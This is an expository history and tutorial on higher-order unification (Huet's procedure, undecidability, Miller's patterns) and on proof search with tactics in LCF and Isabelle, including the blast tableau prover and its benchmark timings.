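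Even checking a step that someone else wrote can require finding an unknown function. Carnap, a program that checks students' logic exercises in a web browser, stores the rule for "for all" as a template, from ∀x. P x to P t. Leach-Krouse explains in *Carnap* (2018) that if a student goes from ∀x. (R x ∧ Q x) to R (f a) ∧ Q (f a), the program must find P := λx. R x ∧ Q x and t := f a to recognise the step.

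### The problem in typed lambda calculus

In what follows, capital letters such as F and G are unknowns (Lean would write ?F and ?G), and other letters are constants unless a λ binds them. A higher-order unification problem is a finite set of equations between typed terms:

```
t₁ = u₁, …, tₙ = uₙ
```

A solution, or unifier, gives each unknown a value of the right type so that both sides of every equation have the same normal form, the form reached when nothing remains to compute.

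The procedure may use only beta-reduction, the renaming of bound variables (alpha-conversion), and eta-conversion, which identifies λx. f x with f, provided that x does not occur free in f. In Lean, λx. x + 3 was an answer to ?F 4 = 7 because Lean's computation includes arithmetic. Here 3, 7 and + are constants with no meaning, so the only answer to F 4 = 7 is λx. 7.

The value of an unknown may not mention a variable that is bound outside it. Zucker (2024), who implements unification in Python, illustrates this with two equations:

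```
λx. T   = λx. f x x      no solution
λx. T x = λx. f x x      T := λy. f y y
```

In the first equation, T would have to be f x x, but x has no meaning outside its λ. In the second, T receives x as an argument. Quantifiers need no separate treatment, since ∀m. P m is the constant ∀ applied to the term λm. P m.

Without types, the term (λx. x x) (λx. x x) reduces to itself forever and has no normal form to compare. Paulson adds that the untyped calculus contains a term Y for which Y f always equals f (Y f). Y would give every equation of the form F = u F a useless solution. Types rule out such terms, because every typed term reaches a normal form after finitely many reductions.

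### Huet's procedure

The French computer scientist Gérard Huet published the standard procedure for higher-order unification in 1975, and his program UNIF dates from the year before. The procedure alternates between simplifying equations and guessing part of an unknown function.

Both steps depend on the shape of a normal form, which is always a row of λs, then a single symbol, then that symbol's arguments:

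```
λx₁ … xₖ. h t₁ … tₚ
```

The symbol h is the head. If h is a constant or a bound variable, no substitution for the unknowns can change it, and the term is called rigid. If h is an unknown, the term is called flexible. The procedure uses eta-conversion to write out missing arguments, so that two terms of the same type begin with the same number of λs. It can then drop the λs, provided it records which variables they bound.

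The simplifying step handles equations in which both heads are fixed. If the heads differ, the equation has no solution and this branch of the search fails. If they agree, the procedure replaces the equation with one equation for each pair of arguments. First-order unification does the same. Huch (2020), in *Higher Order Unification*, notes that the step always terminates, because each replacement removes symbols, and that it neither loses nor adds solutions.

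The guessing step takes an equation with an unknown head on one side and a fixed head on the other:

```
F t₁ … tₚ = h u₁ … uₙ

imitation       F := λx₁ … xₚ. h  (H₁ x₁ … xₚ) … (Hₙ x₁ … xₚ)
projection i    F := λx₁ … xₚ. xᵢ (H₁ x₁ … xₚ) … (Hₘ x₁ … xₚ)
```

Imitation copies the fixed head h into F. Projection makes F use its i-th argument, xᵢ, as the head, and m is the number of arguments xᵢ takes. If xᵢ is a number, m is zero and the projection is λx₁ … xₚ. xᵢ. The new unknowns H₁, H₂, … stand for the parts of F still to be determined, and each receives all of F's arguments because it might depend on any of them. Projection is possible only if xᵢ returns the same type of result as F. Imitation is possible only if h is a constant, because F's value cannot contain a variable bound outside it.

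These guesses cover every case because the head of F's normal form is either one of F's own arguments, which is a projection, or a symbol that remains the head when F is applied and must therefore equal h. If F has p arguments, the equation produces at most p + 1 branches. The procedure applies each guess to all the equations, simplifies them again and continues.

Equations such as F a = G b, with an unknown head on each side, have so many solutions that listing them is hopeless. An earlier complete procedure, by Jensen and Pietrzykowski, did try to enumerate them. Huet's procedure stops and reports success as soon as only such equations are left, because they always have a solution. It is enough to make every remaining unknown function ignore its arguments and return the same new value c:

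```
F := λx₁ … xₚ. c
G := λy₁ … yₙ. c
```

Both sides of the equation then reduce to c. If the equations have several result types, one such value for each type solves them all. Paulson warns that this solution discards too much information. If F a = G b remains after one step of a proof and a later step determines F, the prover still needs the equation to determine how G depends on F. He therefore recommends storing these equations as constraints on later unifications.

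### A search tree for F 3 = 3 + 3

Proving even (3 + 3) from k = 3 required a solution to P 3 = even (3 + 3). P has one argument, a number, and returns a statement, so projection has the wrong type. Imitation gives P := λx. even (F x), and simplifying leaves F 3 = 3 + 3. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, use this equation to show how higher-order unification differs from the first-order kind. Its head on the right is +, which takes two arguments:

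```
F 3 = 3 + 3
├─ projection: F := λx. x             3 = 3 + 3     fails
└─ imitation:  F := λx. H x + K x     H 3 = 3 and K 3 = 3
   ├─ projection: H := λx. x          K 3 = 3
   │  ├─ projection: K := λx. x       F = λx. x + x
   │  └─ imitation:  K := λx. 3       F = λx. x + 3
   └─ imitation:  H := λx. 3          K 3 = 3
      ├─ projection: K := λx. x       F = λx. 3 + x
      └─ imitation:  K := λx. 3       F = λx. 3 + 3
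```

The first projection fails because 3 and + are different heads. Imitation splits the problem into two equations, one for each side of the plus sign. Each equation has two solutions, because the 3 can come from F's argument or already be in F, so there are four solutions in total.

None of the four answers is a special case of another, so the program has to choose. Paulson discusses the same equation with 0 in place of 3. He considers λx. x + x the most natural answer, the next two sometimes useful and the last rarely so. In the proof about k, λx. 3 + 3 replaces nothing, so the goal stays the same. He therefore advises trying projection before imitation, which produces the answers in the order shown.

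The number of unifiers rises quickly with the number of unknowns. Suppose F X, where both F and X are unknown, must be unified with a constant A applied to q different constants. Paulson counts q + 2 unifiers. With two unknown arguments, F X Y, there are q² + q + 3. For q = 10, the second unknown argument raises the count from 12 to 113.

Bound variables can limit the search, because imitation is impossible when the head on the right is a bound variable. Huch works through an equation in which F occurs inside its own argument, λx. F (c (F x)) = λx. c x. Projection gives F := λz. z, which makes both sides c x. Imitation gives F := λz. c (H z), which leaves H (c (c (H x))) = x. The head on the right is now the bound variable x, so only projection is possible, and it gives c (c x) = x, which fails. The search then ends with exactly one solution.

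### Equations with infinitely many answers

Other searches do not end. Let f be a constant function and a a constant:

```
F (f a) = f (F a)
├─ projection: F := λx. x           f a = f a              F = λx. x
└─ imitation:  F := λx. f (G x)     G (f a) = f (G a)      same equation, with G for F
```

Projection solves the equation at once. Imitation leads back to the original equation, with a new name for the unknown, after the outer f is removed from both sides. Imitating zero or more times and then projecting gives the answers λx. x, λx. f x, λx. f (f x) and so on. Again, none of them is more general than another, so no finite list covers them all.

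For a program, the order of the branches now matters even more than it did in Prolog. A depth-first search that tries imitation first goes down the endless branch and never returns any of the infinitely many answers. If it tries projection first, it finds them one after another. But the program cannot collect all the answers before it goes on with the proof. It has to take one, continue, and come back for the next if the proof fails. When the proof fails for every answer, the program will come back forever. (Isabelle computes unifiers one at a time, on demand.)

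Recurring unknowns also make the occurs check, the first-order test that rejects x = f(x), unreliable. The equation X = F X has solutions, for example F := λy. y. Huet found a weaker check that applies when only fixed symbols stand above the repeated unknown, as in X = f X, which has no solution. This check misses some unsolvable equations. In unclear cases, Paulson writes, the prover's builder has to decide whether a long search or a missed unifier is worse.

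### Undecidability

Before Huet published his procedure, Cláudio Lucchesi in 1972 and Huet himself in 1973 had independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every third-order unification problem, whether it has a solution. In a second-order problem, the unknown functions take only plain values, such as numbers, as arguments, while in a third-order problem they may also take functions of plain values. A third-order example, due to Marek Zaionc, is F (λx. x) = a, whose solutions are λy. a, λy. y a, λy. y (y a) and so on.

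In 1981 Warren Goldfarb proved that second-order unification is undecidable too. A prover therefore can't avoid undecidability just by restricting itself to second-order terms, although, as Paulson notes, those terms are enough to represent the rules of first-order logic.

Goldfarb reduced Hilbert's tenth problem to unification. This is the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation, such as x² + 1 = 2y², has a solution in whole numbers. Davis and Putnam did much of the work on it together with Julia Robinson, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can solve it. Goldfarb showed how to translate any such equation into unification problems. In simplified form, the translation begins with the equation that had infinitely many answers:

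```
F (f a) = f (F a)      F applies f some number of times, say m
F (G a) = H a          m + n = k
```

The only solutions to the first equation are the functions that apply f zero times, once, twice and so on, so an unknown that satisfies it stands for a natural number. If F, G and H stand for m, n and k, the second equation holds exactly when m + n = k, because applying f n times and then m more times must give the same term as applying it k times.

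Multiplication requires another unknown, T, which builds a list of pairs of numbers from a given starting pair. One more equation requires T's list from (0, 0), with the pair (k, n) added at the end, to equal (0, 0) followed by T's list from (m, 1). For the two lists to agree, each pair must exceed the one before it by m in the first place and 1 in the second, which gives (0, 0), (m, 1), (2m, 2) and so on. The last pair, (k, n), fits only if k = m · n. Addition and multiplication are enough to translate any polynomial equation into a second-order unification problem, so an algorithm for second-order unification would solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

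Higher-order unification is nevertheless semidecidable, meaning that a procedure can find a solution whenever one exists but may run forever when there is none. Huch proves this for Huet's procedure by taking any solution and following the branches that agree with it. Each guess fixes the outermost symbol of some unknown's value, which leaves less of the solution to find. For instance, F = λx. x + 3 takes one guess each for +, x and 3. Every solvable problem therefore has a finite successful branch. Each level of the search tree has finitely many nodes, so a breadth-first search will reach the end of that branch.

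Changing one letter in the earlier equation gives F (f a) = f (F b), which has no solution. Projection leads to f a = f b, which fails because a and b are different constants. Imitation leads to G (f a) = f (G b), which is the same equation with G in place of F, so the search runs forever. A program could detect this particular repetition, but by Goldfarb's theorem no set of such tests can detect every unsolvable problem.

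A user who has waited an hour therefore cannot tell whether the program will find an answer in another minute or whether no answer exists. Limiting the depth of the search ensures that it ends, but the program may then miss solutions. The program cannot calculate a safe limit from the equation, because searching to that depth would decide an undecidable problem. Paulson found it unfortunate that each resolution step in a prover based on higher-order unification is undecidable, when theorem proving as a whole already is. He also considered limiting the search and thought the results unpredictable.

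A less drastic remedy is matching, in which only one side of the equation contains unknowns. F 3 = 3 + 3 is a matching problem, unlike F (f a) = f (F a), where F appears on both sides. Second-order matching is decidable, and Paulson suggested in 1985 that combining it with first-order unification might be a practical compromise. Huet told him that it was still an open question whether matching is decidable at every order, and Colin Stirling proved that it is only in 2009. Even second-order matching is NP-complete, but Leach-Krouse reports that Carnap, which needs only matching with fairly simple terms, solves its problems quickly with Huet's procedure.

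### Miller's patterns

Dale Miller found a better place to draw the line in 1991, while designing Lλ, a logic programming language related to Prolog. A term is a pattern if each unknown function in it is applied only to distinct bound variables. An unknown without arguments, as in first-order unification, satisfies the condition trivially. Of the following equations, only the first consists of patterns:

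```
λx. λy. F y x = λx. λy. x − y     F := λy. λx. x − y
F 3 = 3 + 3                       3 is a constant: four answers
λx. F x x = λx. x                 x is repeated: F := λy. λz. y  or  F := λy. λz. z
```

Both parts of the condition remove an ambiguity. In F 3 = 3 + 3, each 3 on the right may come from F's argument or from F itself. A bound variable cannot come from F itself, because F's value lies outside the λ that binds the variable, so if the variable appears in the result, F must have received it as an argument. If all the arguments are different, it can have come from only one of them.

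The effect is easy to see in the search tree for F 3 = 3 + 3 when a bound variable takes the place of 3:

```
λx. F x = λx. x + x
```

Projecting F fails as before, and imitation leaves the equations H x = x and K x = x. This time H and K cannot imitate x, so both must be projections. Of the four answers, only F := λx. x + x remains.

Pattern unification is an algorithm that uses this observation to avoid guessing. It first removes matching λs and breaks up equations whose heads are both fixed, as Huet's simplifying step does. The remaining equations have at least one unknown head.

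If the other head is fixed, as in F x y = t, the algorithm checks that F does not occur in t. This occurs check is reliable again, because the arguments of an unknown are now only variables. It also checks that t contains no bound variables except x and y. Then the answer is F := λx. λy. t. The equation λx. λy. F x = λx. λy. x + y, for example, has no solution, because F never receives y. If the forbidden variable is only an argument of another unknown, the algorithm can remove it:

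```
λx. λy. F x = λx. λy. s (G x y)

G := λx. λy. H x
F := λx. s (H x)
```

F cannot depend on y, so G must ignore y as well. The new unknown H stands for whatever G does with x.

The algorithm also solves equations with an unknown at the head of each side. Huet's procedure leaves these unsolved because in general they have no best solution, but for patterns they do. In F x y = G y z, only y is available on both sides, so the algorithm sets F := λx. λy. H y and G := λy. λz. H y. If both sides have the same unknown at the head, the algorithm keeps only the argument positions that agree. In F x y = F y x none agree, so F must ignore both arguments. (Addition is not a counterexample, because x + y and y + x are different terms.)

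Every step is forced, and a new unknown such as H represents exactly the freedom that a solution leaves. The algorithm therefore stops either with a most general unifier, as in the first-order case, or after establishing that no unifier exists. In 1993 Zhenyu Qian showed that this can be done in time proportional to the size of the terms.

The condition covers one of the two proof steps that required an unknown function. In the induction rule, P is applied to the bound variable m, so unifying ∀m. P m with ∀m. 0 + m = m is a pattern problem with a single answer. The condition does not cover replacing equals by equals, because the argument in P b can be any term, and no algorithm can remove the choice of which occurrences to replace.

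Some ordinary definitions also fall outside the pattern fragment. Prehofer (1994), in *Higher-Order Narrowing*, gives the example of map, which applies a function to every element of a list. Its defining equation contains F X, where X is the first element of the list and is itself an unknown. One way to handle such terms, used in the logic programming languages λProlog and Twelf, is to solve only pattern equations and postpone the others until further substitutions turn them into patterns. For example, F (G x) becomes the pattern F x if a later substitution replaces G with λz. z.

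Other researchers have tried to widen the condition itself. Tomer Libal and Miller allow arguments built from constants and bound variables, such as g x, under restrictions that preserve the single most general answer. Niederhauser and Middeldorp (2026), in *Unification of Deterministic Higher-Order Patterns*, drop one of these restrictions, which applies to the whole problem rather than just to the arguments of one unknown. Their procedure is sound and complete, but problems may again have several independent answers, and whether this larger class is decidable is still open. Chen and Pfenning (2023), in *A Saturation-Based Unification Algorithm for Higher-Order Rational Patterns*, instead extend patterns to terms that contain themselves, so that X = f X has an infinite solution, and prove that unification remains decidable with most general unifiers.

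### How often patterns are enough

The practical value of Miller's condition depends on how many real problems satisfy it. Isabelle was a good test because it had used Huet's procedure since the mid-1980s. Paulson's first implementation was practical but slow, even though many of its problems were first-order or nearly so. Tobias Nipkow then wrote a short program for pattern unification, published it in *Functional unification of higher-order patterns* (1993), and added it to Isabelle.

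Nipkow also measured what share of Isabelle's unifications the new algorithm covered. Paulson cites the high share in *Strategic Principles in the Design of Isabelle* when he suggests that one could base a proof assistant on pattern unification alone. Paulson and colleagues likewise state that most unification problems in Isabelle are patterns. These problems arise from people using Isabelle with rules that its users and developers have written, so the share might differ in a system whose rules are written or used differently.

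Isabelle kept both algorithms. It tries pattern unification first and calls Huet's procedure only if a term is not a pattern. The source file *Pure/pattern.ML*, by Nipkow, Heinzelmann and Berghofer, therefore distinguishes two kinds of failure, `Unif` for terms that have no unifier and `Pattern` for terms that are not patterns.

Patterns also gave Isabelle a way to rewrite formulas that contain quantifiers. One of its rules moves a statement out of the scope of "for all":

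```
(∀x. P ∨ Q x) = P ∨ (∀x. Q x)
```

Textbooks add the condition that x must not occur in P. No separate check is needed here, because P does not take x as an argument. The left-hand side matches ∀x. (a = b ∨ x > 0), with P := (a = b) and Q := λx. x > 0. It does not match ∀x. (x = 0 ∨ x > 0), because P would have to contain x.

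## 1972–1999: Tactics in LCF and backtracking in Isabelle

Higher-order unification can return several answers, so a prover that uses it must be able to try another when the first does not lead to a proof. Isabelle gained this ability in the 1980s through a change to the design of Edinburgh LCF, an older proof assistant.

LCF stands for Logic for Computable Functions, Dana Scott's formal system for reasoning about programs. Robin Milner wrote a proof checker for it at Stanford in 1972. Large proofs exhausted its memory, and users could not add their own proof commands. As Paulson recounts in *Isabelle*, Milner then looked for a compromise between fully automatic proving, which seemed impossibly difficult, and checking proofs one step at a time, which seemed impossibly tedious. His group at Edinburgh built a proof checker that users could program. *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) dates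 its first announcement to 1975.

### Theorems as a protected type

Users programmed Edinburgh LCF in ML, short for "metalanguage". Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, credits Milner with the design of both the language and its type system. ML rejects a program that uses a value of the wrong type, such as a number where a function expects a theorem. Milner made theorems an abstract type, which means that programs can create and handle them only through a fixed set of functions. For the type `thm`, these functions are the inference rules of the logic:

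```
CONJ : thm → thm → thm       from A and B to A ∧ B
MP   : thm → thm → thm       from A → B and A to B
GEN  : term → thm → thm      from P x to ∀x. P x
```

However complex a user's ML program is, any value of type `thm` it returns must have been derived from axioms by these rules. LCF therefore did not have to store proofs, which solved Milner's memory problem.

Each function checks its arguments and fails if its inference rule doesn't apply to them. `MP` fails if its first argument is not an implication. `GEN` fails if x occurs in the theorem's assumptions. Without that check, one could assume x = 0, generalise to "every y is 0", and obtain x = 0 → ∀y. y = 0. Substituting 0 for x would then prove that every number is 0.

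The protection depends on these functions being coded correctly. Paulson recalls that LCF users found a serious bug every year or so, usually involving the mishandling of bound variables in some strange situation.

### Tactics that return one result

The rules work forwards, from known theorems to new ones. People usually prefer to work backwards from the statement they want, so LCF also has tactics. An LCF tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a function called a validation. `CONJ_TAC`, for example, turns the goal A ∧ B into the subgoals A and B. Its validation takes theorems for A and B and calls `CONJ` to combine them.

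Tactics lie outside the kernel, so a wrong validation can only waste the user's time. It can waste a lot, because LCF normally runs validations only after the user has solved the last subgoal. *50 years of proof assistants* adds that Edinburgh LCF had no notion of a current goal, so users had to track the tree of subgoals themselves.

Tacticals are functions that combine tactics:

- `T THEN U` applies T, then applies U to every subgoal that T left.
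- `T ORELSE U` applies T, or U if T fails.
- `REPEAT T` applies T again and again until it fails.

With these three, a user can describe a whole proof strategy in a line. A small example shows what they cannot do. Suppose we know P a, P b and Q b, and want to prove that some x satisfies both P and Q:

```
∃x. P x ∧ Q x
```

P might mean "is prime" and Q "is even", with 3 for a and 2 for b. Edinburgh LCF could not state this goal because its logic lacked "there exists". Paulson's successor system, Cambridge LCF, added it, along with a tactic `EXISTS_TAC` that needs the value of x as an argument. In what follows, `ASM_TAC` stands for a tactic that closes a goal found among the assumptions. If the user guesses a, the proof fails at the last step:

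```
EXISTS_TAC a      P a ∧ Q a
CONJ_TAC          P a  and  Q a
ASM_TAC           closes P a, fails on Q a
```

It is tempting to let `ORELSE` make the choice:

```
(EXISTS_TAC a ORELSE EXISTS_TAC b) THEN CONJ_TAC THEN ASM_TAC
```

This fails too. `EXISTS_TAC a` succeeds because it accepts any value of the right type, so `ORELSE` returns its result and never runs `EXISTS_TAC b`. When `ASM_TAC` later fails on Q a, `ORELSE` has already finished, and its single result does not include the alternative.

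The user can repair the script by moving the rest of the proof inside `ORELSE`:

```
(EXISTS_TAC a THEN CONJ_TAC THEN ASM_TAC) ORELSE
(EXISTS_TAC b THEN CONJ_TAC THEN ASM_TAC)
```

Now the failure happens within the first alternative, and `ORELSE` tries the second. So LCF can backtrack, but only if the person writing the script knows beforehand which values to try and how far the proof must get before a bad value causes a failure. A general-purpose tactic cannot backtrack this way, because it has no access to the steps that will follow it.

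Having to name the value first is itself an obstacle to finding a proof. Paulson compares it to proving that a program takes at most kn² steps for some constant k. The finished proof should contain enough information to work out k, but nobody will find it if they have to guess k at the start.

Stefan Sokołowski tackled both problems within Edinburgh LCF by writing ML tactics that left placeholders in goals, filled them by unification and did some simple backtracking. With a placeholder, the example has the subgoals P ?x and Q ?x. One tactic call might prove the first with ?x := a and another might prove the second with ?x := b, but ?x must have the same value in both. Paulson suspected that Sokołowski's version of `THEN` mishandled such conflicts, and preferred to pass one set of values from each subgoal to the next. But he was impressed by how clearly Sokołowski's proofs showed their overall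 structure.

### Rules as templates

Paulson began Isabelle in 1985 as a prover for Per Martin-Löf's constructive type theory, a logic in which proofs are also programs. He wanted unification and backtracking, as in Prolog. He had written a lot of code before he discovered that first-order unification could not construct the functions these proofs need, so he turned to Huet's procedure.

Higher-order unification made LCF's way of representing rules unnecessary. An LCF rule is a piece of program code. The system cannot print it or run it backwards, so each rule needs a separate tactic. Isabelle stores a rule as a template:

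```
exI      ?F ?x ⟹ ∃x. ?F x
conjI    ?A ⟹ ?B ⟹ ?A ∧ ?B
```

The arrow ⟹ separates a rule's premises from its conclusion. To apply a rule backwards, Isabelle unifies the rule's conclusion with a subgoal and replaces the subgoal with the rule's premises. Prolog does the same with a clause, except that in Isabelle the unknowns may be functions. A single tactic, `resolve_tac`, applies every rule this way. For forward proof, Isabelle instead unifies a theorem with one of the rule's premises.

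The state of an unfinished proof has the same form as a rule. Isabelle represents it as a theorem which asserts that the remaining subgoals imply the original goal. The first state is trivially true because the goal implies itself. Leaving out the three known facts, the example begins like this:

```
∃x. P x ∧ Q x   ⟹ ∃x. P x ∧ Q x       start
P ?x ∧ Q ?x     ⟹ ∃x. P x ∧ Q x       exI, with ?F := λx. P x ∧ Q x
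P ?x ⟹ Q ?x    ⟹ ∃x. P x ∧ Q x       conjI
```

Each line is a theorem that the kernel has already accepted, so Isabelle does not need validations that might fail at the end. Once no premises are left, the state is the theorem the user wanted.

### Lists of alternatives

The other change is that an Isabelle tactic returns a list of possible next states, and an empty list means failure. According to *Theory Tactic*, a chapter of the Isabelle manual, the list for a resolution step covers every choice of rule, assumption and unifier. `THEN` applies its second tactic to each state in the list and joins the resulting lists into one.

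That is all the example needs. Here is the whole proof, where 1 means the first open subgoal and `assume_tac` closes a subgoal by unifying it with an assumption (current versions of Isabelle require one more argument):

```
resolve_tac [exI] 1 THEN resolve_tac [conjI] 1
  THEN assume_tac 1 THEN assume_tac 1
```

And these are the lists of states that it produces, showing only the open subgoals:

```
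resolve_tac [exI] 1      [ P ?x ∧ Q ?x ]
resolve_tac [conjI] 1    [ P ?x and Q ?x ]
assume_tac 1             [ Q a,  Q b ]            ?x := a  or  ?x := b
assume_tac 1             [ ] joined to [ proved ]
```

P ?x matches both P a and P b, so the first `assume_tac` returns a list of two states. The second `assume_tac` returns nothing from the state with Q a, but returns a finished proof from the state with Q b. The script contains no reference to a, b or going back. Isabelle backtracks by moving on to the next state in the list.

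The lists are lazy, so Isabelle computes an element only when it is needed. Each list holds a function that produces the rest. In the example, Isabelle does not construct the state with Q b until the state with Q a has failed. Laziness also lets a tactic return the infinitely many answers that some unification problems have.

A user working by hand can also use these lists. After the first `assume_tac`, Isabelle shows the subgoal Q a. The user sees that it is hopeless and enters the command `back`, and Isabelle takes the next state from the saved list and shows Q b. *theory Tactical*, from a guide to programming Isabelle, describes `back` as the command through which ordinary users encounter the lazy lists.

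In Isabelle, `ORELSE` still discards its second tactic if the first returns any state, so a script that offers a and b through `ORELSE` fails just as in LCF. Another tactical, `APPEND`, joins the results of both tactics, which avoids missed proofs but may require much more search.

The order of the subgoals also matters. Q ?x matches only Q b, so a script that starts with Q ?x sets ?x to b immediately and never backtracks. Paulson advises postponing a goal whose unknowns allow too many rules to match, because solving other goals may fill in those unknowns.

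None of this depends on higher-order unification, and Paulson remarks that LCF could have used multiple results too.

### Interchangeable search strategies

The script for the example lists its rules in the right order. To let the program find the order, the user writes a tactic for one step and passes it to a search function:

```
step = assume_tac 1 APPEND resolve_tac [exI, conjI] 1
DEPTH_SOLVE step
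```

`DEPTH_SOLVE` applies the step, then searches from each resulting state in turn until it reaches one without subgoals. It finds the same four-step proof, again after trying the dead end Q a. Depth-first search with a tactic that applies rules amounts to a slow Prolog interpreter for higher-order terms.

Replacing `DEPTH_SOLVE` with another function changes the search strategy but not the step tactic. Best-first search keeps a list of all waiting states and continues from the one that looks closest to a finished proof. Isabelle usually judges this by size, counting the variables, constants and λs in the state. In the example, the states with Q a and Q b are the same size, so this measure does not distinguish them. It is more useful when one rule shrinks the subgoals and another enlarges them. Iterative deepening would fail on the example with limits of one, two and three steps, then find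 the proof with a limit of four. Breadth-first search is also available but, according to the manual, is too slow for most purposes.

These functions all take a tactic and return a tactic, so users can combine them or write new ones. Norbert Völker, for instance, added A* search, a form of best-first search. Paulson thinks programmers could hardly cope with a Prolog that didn't search depth-first, since they rely on the search order to understand what their programs do. Someone looking for a proof doesn't have that reason to insist on one strategy.

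Early versions of Isabelle were so slow that trivial subgoals could take minutes. Paulson traced this partly to redundant terms that marked which variables a quantifier rule must keep apart, and partly to a flaw in the search for unifiers, which he corrected with a single line of code. Just by applying rules repeatedly, the 1986 version could prove about 35 of the 75 test problems that Francis Jeffry Pelletier published that year.

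### A prover that commits

Robert Boyer and J Moore took a different approach in the other influential prover of the 1970s, the ancestor of today's ACL2. Paulson and colleagues describe its automation as conditional rewriting combined with powerful heuristics for induction. Rewriting replaces a term with an equal one, always in the same direction. A conditional rule such as x ≠ 0 → x/x = 1 applies only if the prover can prove the condition.

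The Boyer–Moore prover rarely undoes its choices. If several inductions are possible, it ranks them, picks one and does not return to the others when the proof gets stuck. It may also generalize a statement by replacing a term with a new variable, and if the more general statement is false, the proof attempt fails. The main exception is that the prover sometimes abandons the subgoals and starts an induction on the original statement. When the prover fails, the user reads the output, finds the formula on which it got stuck and supplies a lemma for the next run.

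A prover of this kind does not need to store a search tree, and its failures are easier to read than those of a search that has tried thousands of branches. Whether it finds a proof depends entirely on the heuristics and the lemmas. It is unsuited to the P and Q example because its logic, based on the programming language Lisp, originally had no "there exists", and the user would have had to name b.

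### Safe and unsafe rules

Isabelle's classical reasoner, a set of automatic tactics, commits to some steps and backtracks over others. It works much like Wang's program, which broke formulas up by removing one connective at a time. But it also accepts rules for whatever concepts the user has defined, such as this one for the intersection of two sets:

```
x ∈ A ⟹ x ∈ B ⟹ x ∈ A ∩ B
```

The alternative is to expand the definition of ∩ and leave the rest to a first-order prover. In *Generic Automatic Proof Tools* (Paulson, 1996), the definition becomes three clauses for resolution and seven for model elimination, a related method. Adding unions and differences makes the search explode. A rule like the one above applies only where ∩ occurs, so hundreds of such rules can coexist.

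Each rule is labelled safe or unsafe. A rule is safe if its premises together are equivalent to its conclusion and each premise is smaller than it. Like Wang's rules, a safe rule never reduces a provable goal to an unprovable one, so the reasoner can apply it at any time without having to reconsider the choice. All other rules are unsafe, and the reasoner uses them only as a last resort. In the example, `conjI` is safe because P x ∧ Q x holds exactly when both parts hold. The rule `exI` is unsafe because the goal may be true even if the chosen value does not satisfy P x ∧ Q x.

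A safe rule can also become risky when the goal contains unknowns. Splitting w ∈ R ∩ S into w ∈ R and w ∈ S is harmless, but the same rule also matches w ∈ ?R by setting ?R := ?R₁ ∩ ?R₂. That value may make another subgoal false. The rule also matches both new subgoals, so the step could repeat forever. The reasoner therefore treats steps that fill in unknowns as guesses.

The most popular of these tactics was `fast`, which searches depth-first. To keep the search from running forever, it uses each "for all" assumption once and then discards it. As a result it cannot prove

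```
∃x. ∀y. R x → R y
```

The proof has to use "there exists" twice. It first uses an arbitrary value c, which leaves R d to prove for some new d. It then uses d itself, because if R d is false, R d → R y is true for every y. Paulson calls the treatment grossly incomplete but says such formulas seldom come up in practice.

A more serious limitation was speed. Isabelle's proof engine performed only a few hundred inferences per second. In a proof about combinators, a small programming language, `fast` handled the four cases of an induction. The first took a fraction of a second, the second about one second, the third about three, and the last more than forty. Paulson admits that a user might well have interrupted the last one.

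### Searching outside the proof engine

Every step that `fast` tried, including the useless ones, went through Isabelle's engine, with its higher-order unification and lazy lists. Paulson's *A Generic Tableau Prover and its Integration with Isabelle* (1999) presented `blast`, a tactic that avoids this by searching in a separate program of about 1,300 lines of ML. For each inference, the program records the corresponding Isabelle tactic. If it finds a proof, it passes the recorded tactics to Isabelle, which applies them to the original goal.

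Since Isabelle checks the result, the search program can take shortcuts that would be unacceptable in a kernel:

- It uses first-order unification, with an extra test that no bound variable escapes from its λ.
- It ignores most types. The equation x = y, for example, calls for different rules depending on whether x is a number, a set or a statement, so the program stores only the types that help it choose.
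- It drops alternatives early. After solving a subgoal, it discards the other ways of solving it unless the solution filled in an unknown that also occurs elsewhere. In the P and Q example it must keep P b as an alternative to P a, because ?x also occurs in Q ?x.

`blast` uses iterative deepening, and its limit is mainly on the number of times it uses "for all" assumptions. Steps that fill in unknowns also count towards the limit. A goal like t ∈ ?X may match dozens of rules, and Paulson found by experiment that the best penalty for such a step was log₄ N, where N is the number of matching rules. With 16 matching rules, the step counts as two ordinary ones. A higher penalty would have lost too many proofs, and a lower one would have let these goals take up too much of the search.

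The replay occasionally fails. Usually the program and Isabelle have ordered the formulas differently, so a tactic acts on the wrong one. More rarely, the program's proof is wrong because it ignored a type that mattered. The program then backtracks and looks for another proof, but seldom finds one, because it has already discarded alternatives on the assumption that its steps were valid.

Paulson tested `blast` on 14 problems, nine of them from Pelletier's collection, on a 300 MHz Pentium Pro. He compared it with `fast` and with leanTAP, a first-order prover of just five Prolog clauses on which he had based his design. These are some of the times, in seconds:

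| Problem | `blast`: search | `blast`: replay | `fast` | leanTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelletier 24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Pelletier 34 | 0.20 | 2.09 | failed | 24.17 |
| Pelletier 38 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Pelletier 43 | 0.05 | 0.06 | failed | 0.01 |
| Halting problem | 10.99 | 8.31 | 220 | over 300 |
| Union of images | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.56 | not applicable |
| Singleton | 0.37 | 0.02 | over 300 | not applicable |

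The last two are statements of set theory. The singleton problem is to prove that if every element of S is a subset of every other, then S has at most one element.

`blast` solved all 14 problems and `fast` solved nine. On those nine, `blast` was between two and eleven times faster, including the replay. The replay took longer than the search on seven of the 14 problems. The most extreme case was Problem 34, where the search took 0.2 seconds and Isabelle then took two seconds to replay 431 tactics. Isabelle's engine took that long on the successful steps alone, which shows why Paulson did not want it to run the failed ones too.

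Counting the replay, leanTAP was faster than `blast` on six of the nine problems that both provers could attempt, though never by much more than a tenth of a second. `blast` was much faster on the two hardest. Paulson chose the problems himself, since no benchmarks existed for provers that accept arbitrary rules, and he warned that first-order puzzles have little relevance to Isabelle's users. His model elimination tactic, `meson`, easily beat `blast` on hard puzzles but found few uses in real proofs. `blast` did well on the subgoals that people had in their own work. In Paulson's proofs about security protocols, a single call to `blast` typically dealt with each case of an induction. To his surprise, the more complete treatment of "for all" made little difference in practice.

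Isabelle's rewriting tool also began as a set of rules that ran on the proof engine, and its developers later recoded it in ML for speed. Paulson concluded that Isabelle's search functions are ideal for trying out new proof methods but less suitable for running them fast.

### The unifier and the kernel

`blast` keeps its own search and unifier outside the kernel, but Isabelle's higher-order unifier is part of the kernel. Resolution is Isabelle's basic inference, and every resolution step depends on the unifier's result. An error in that unifier could in principle produce a false theorem, as the missing occurs check does in Prolog.

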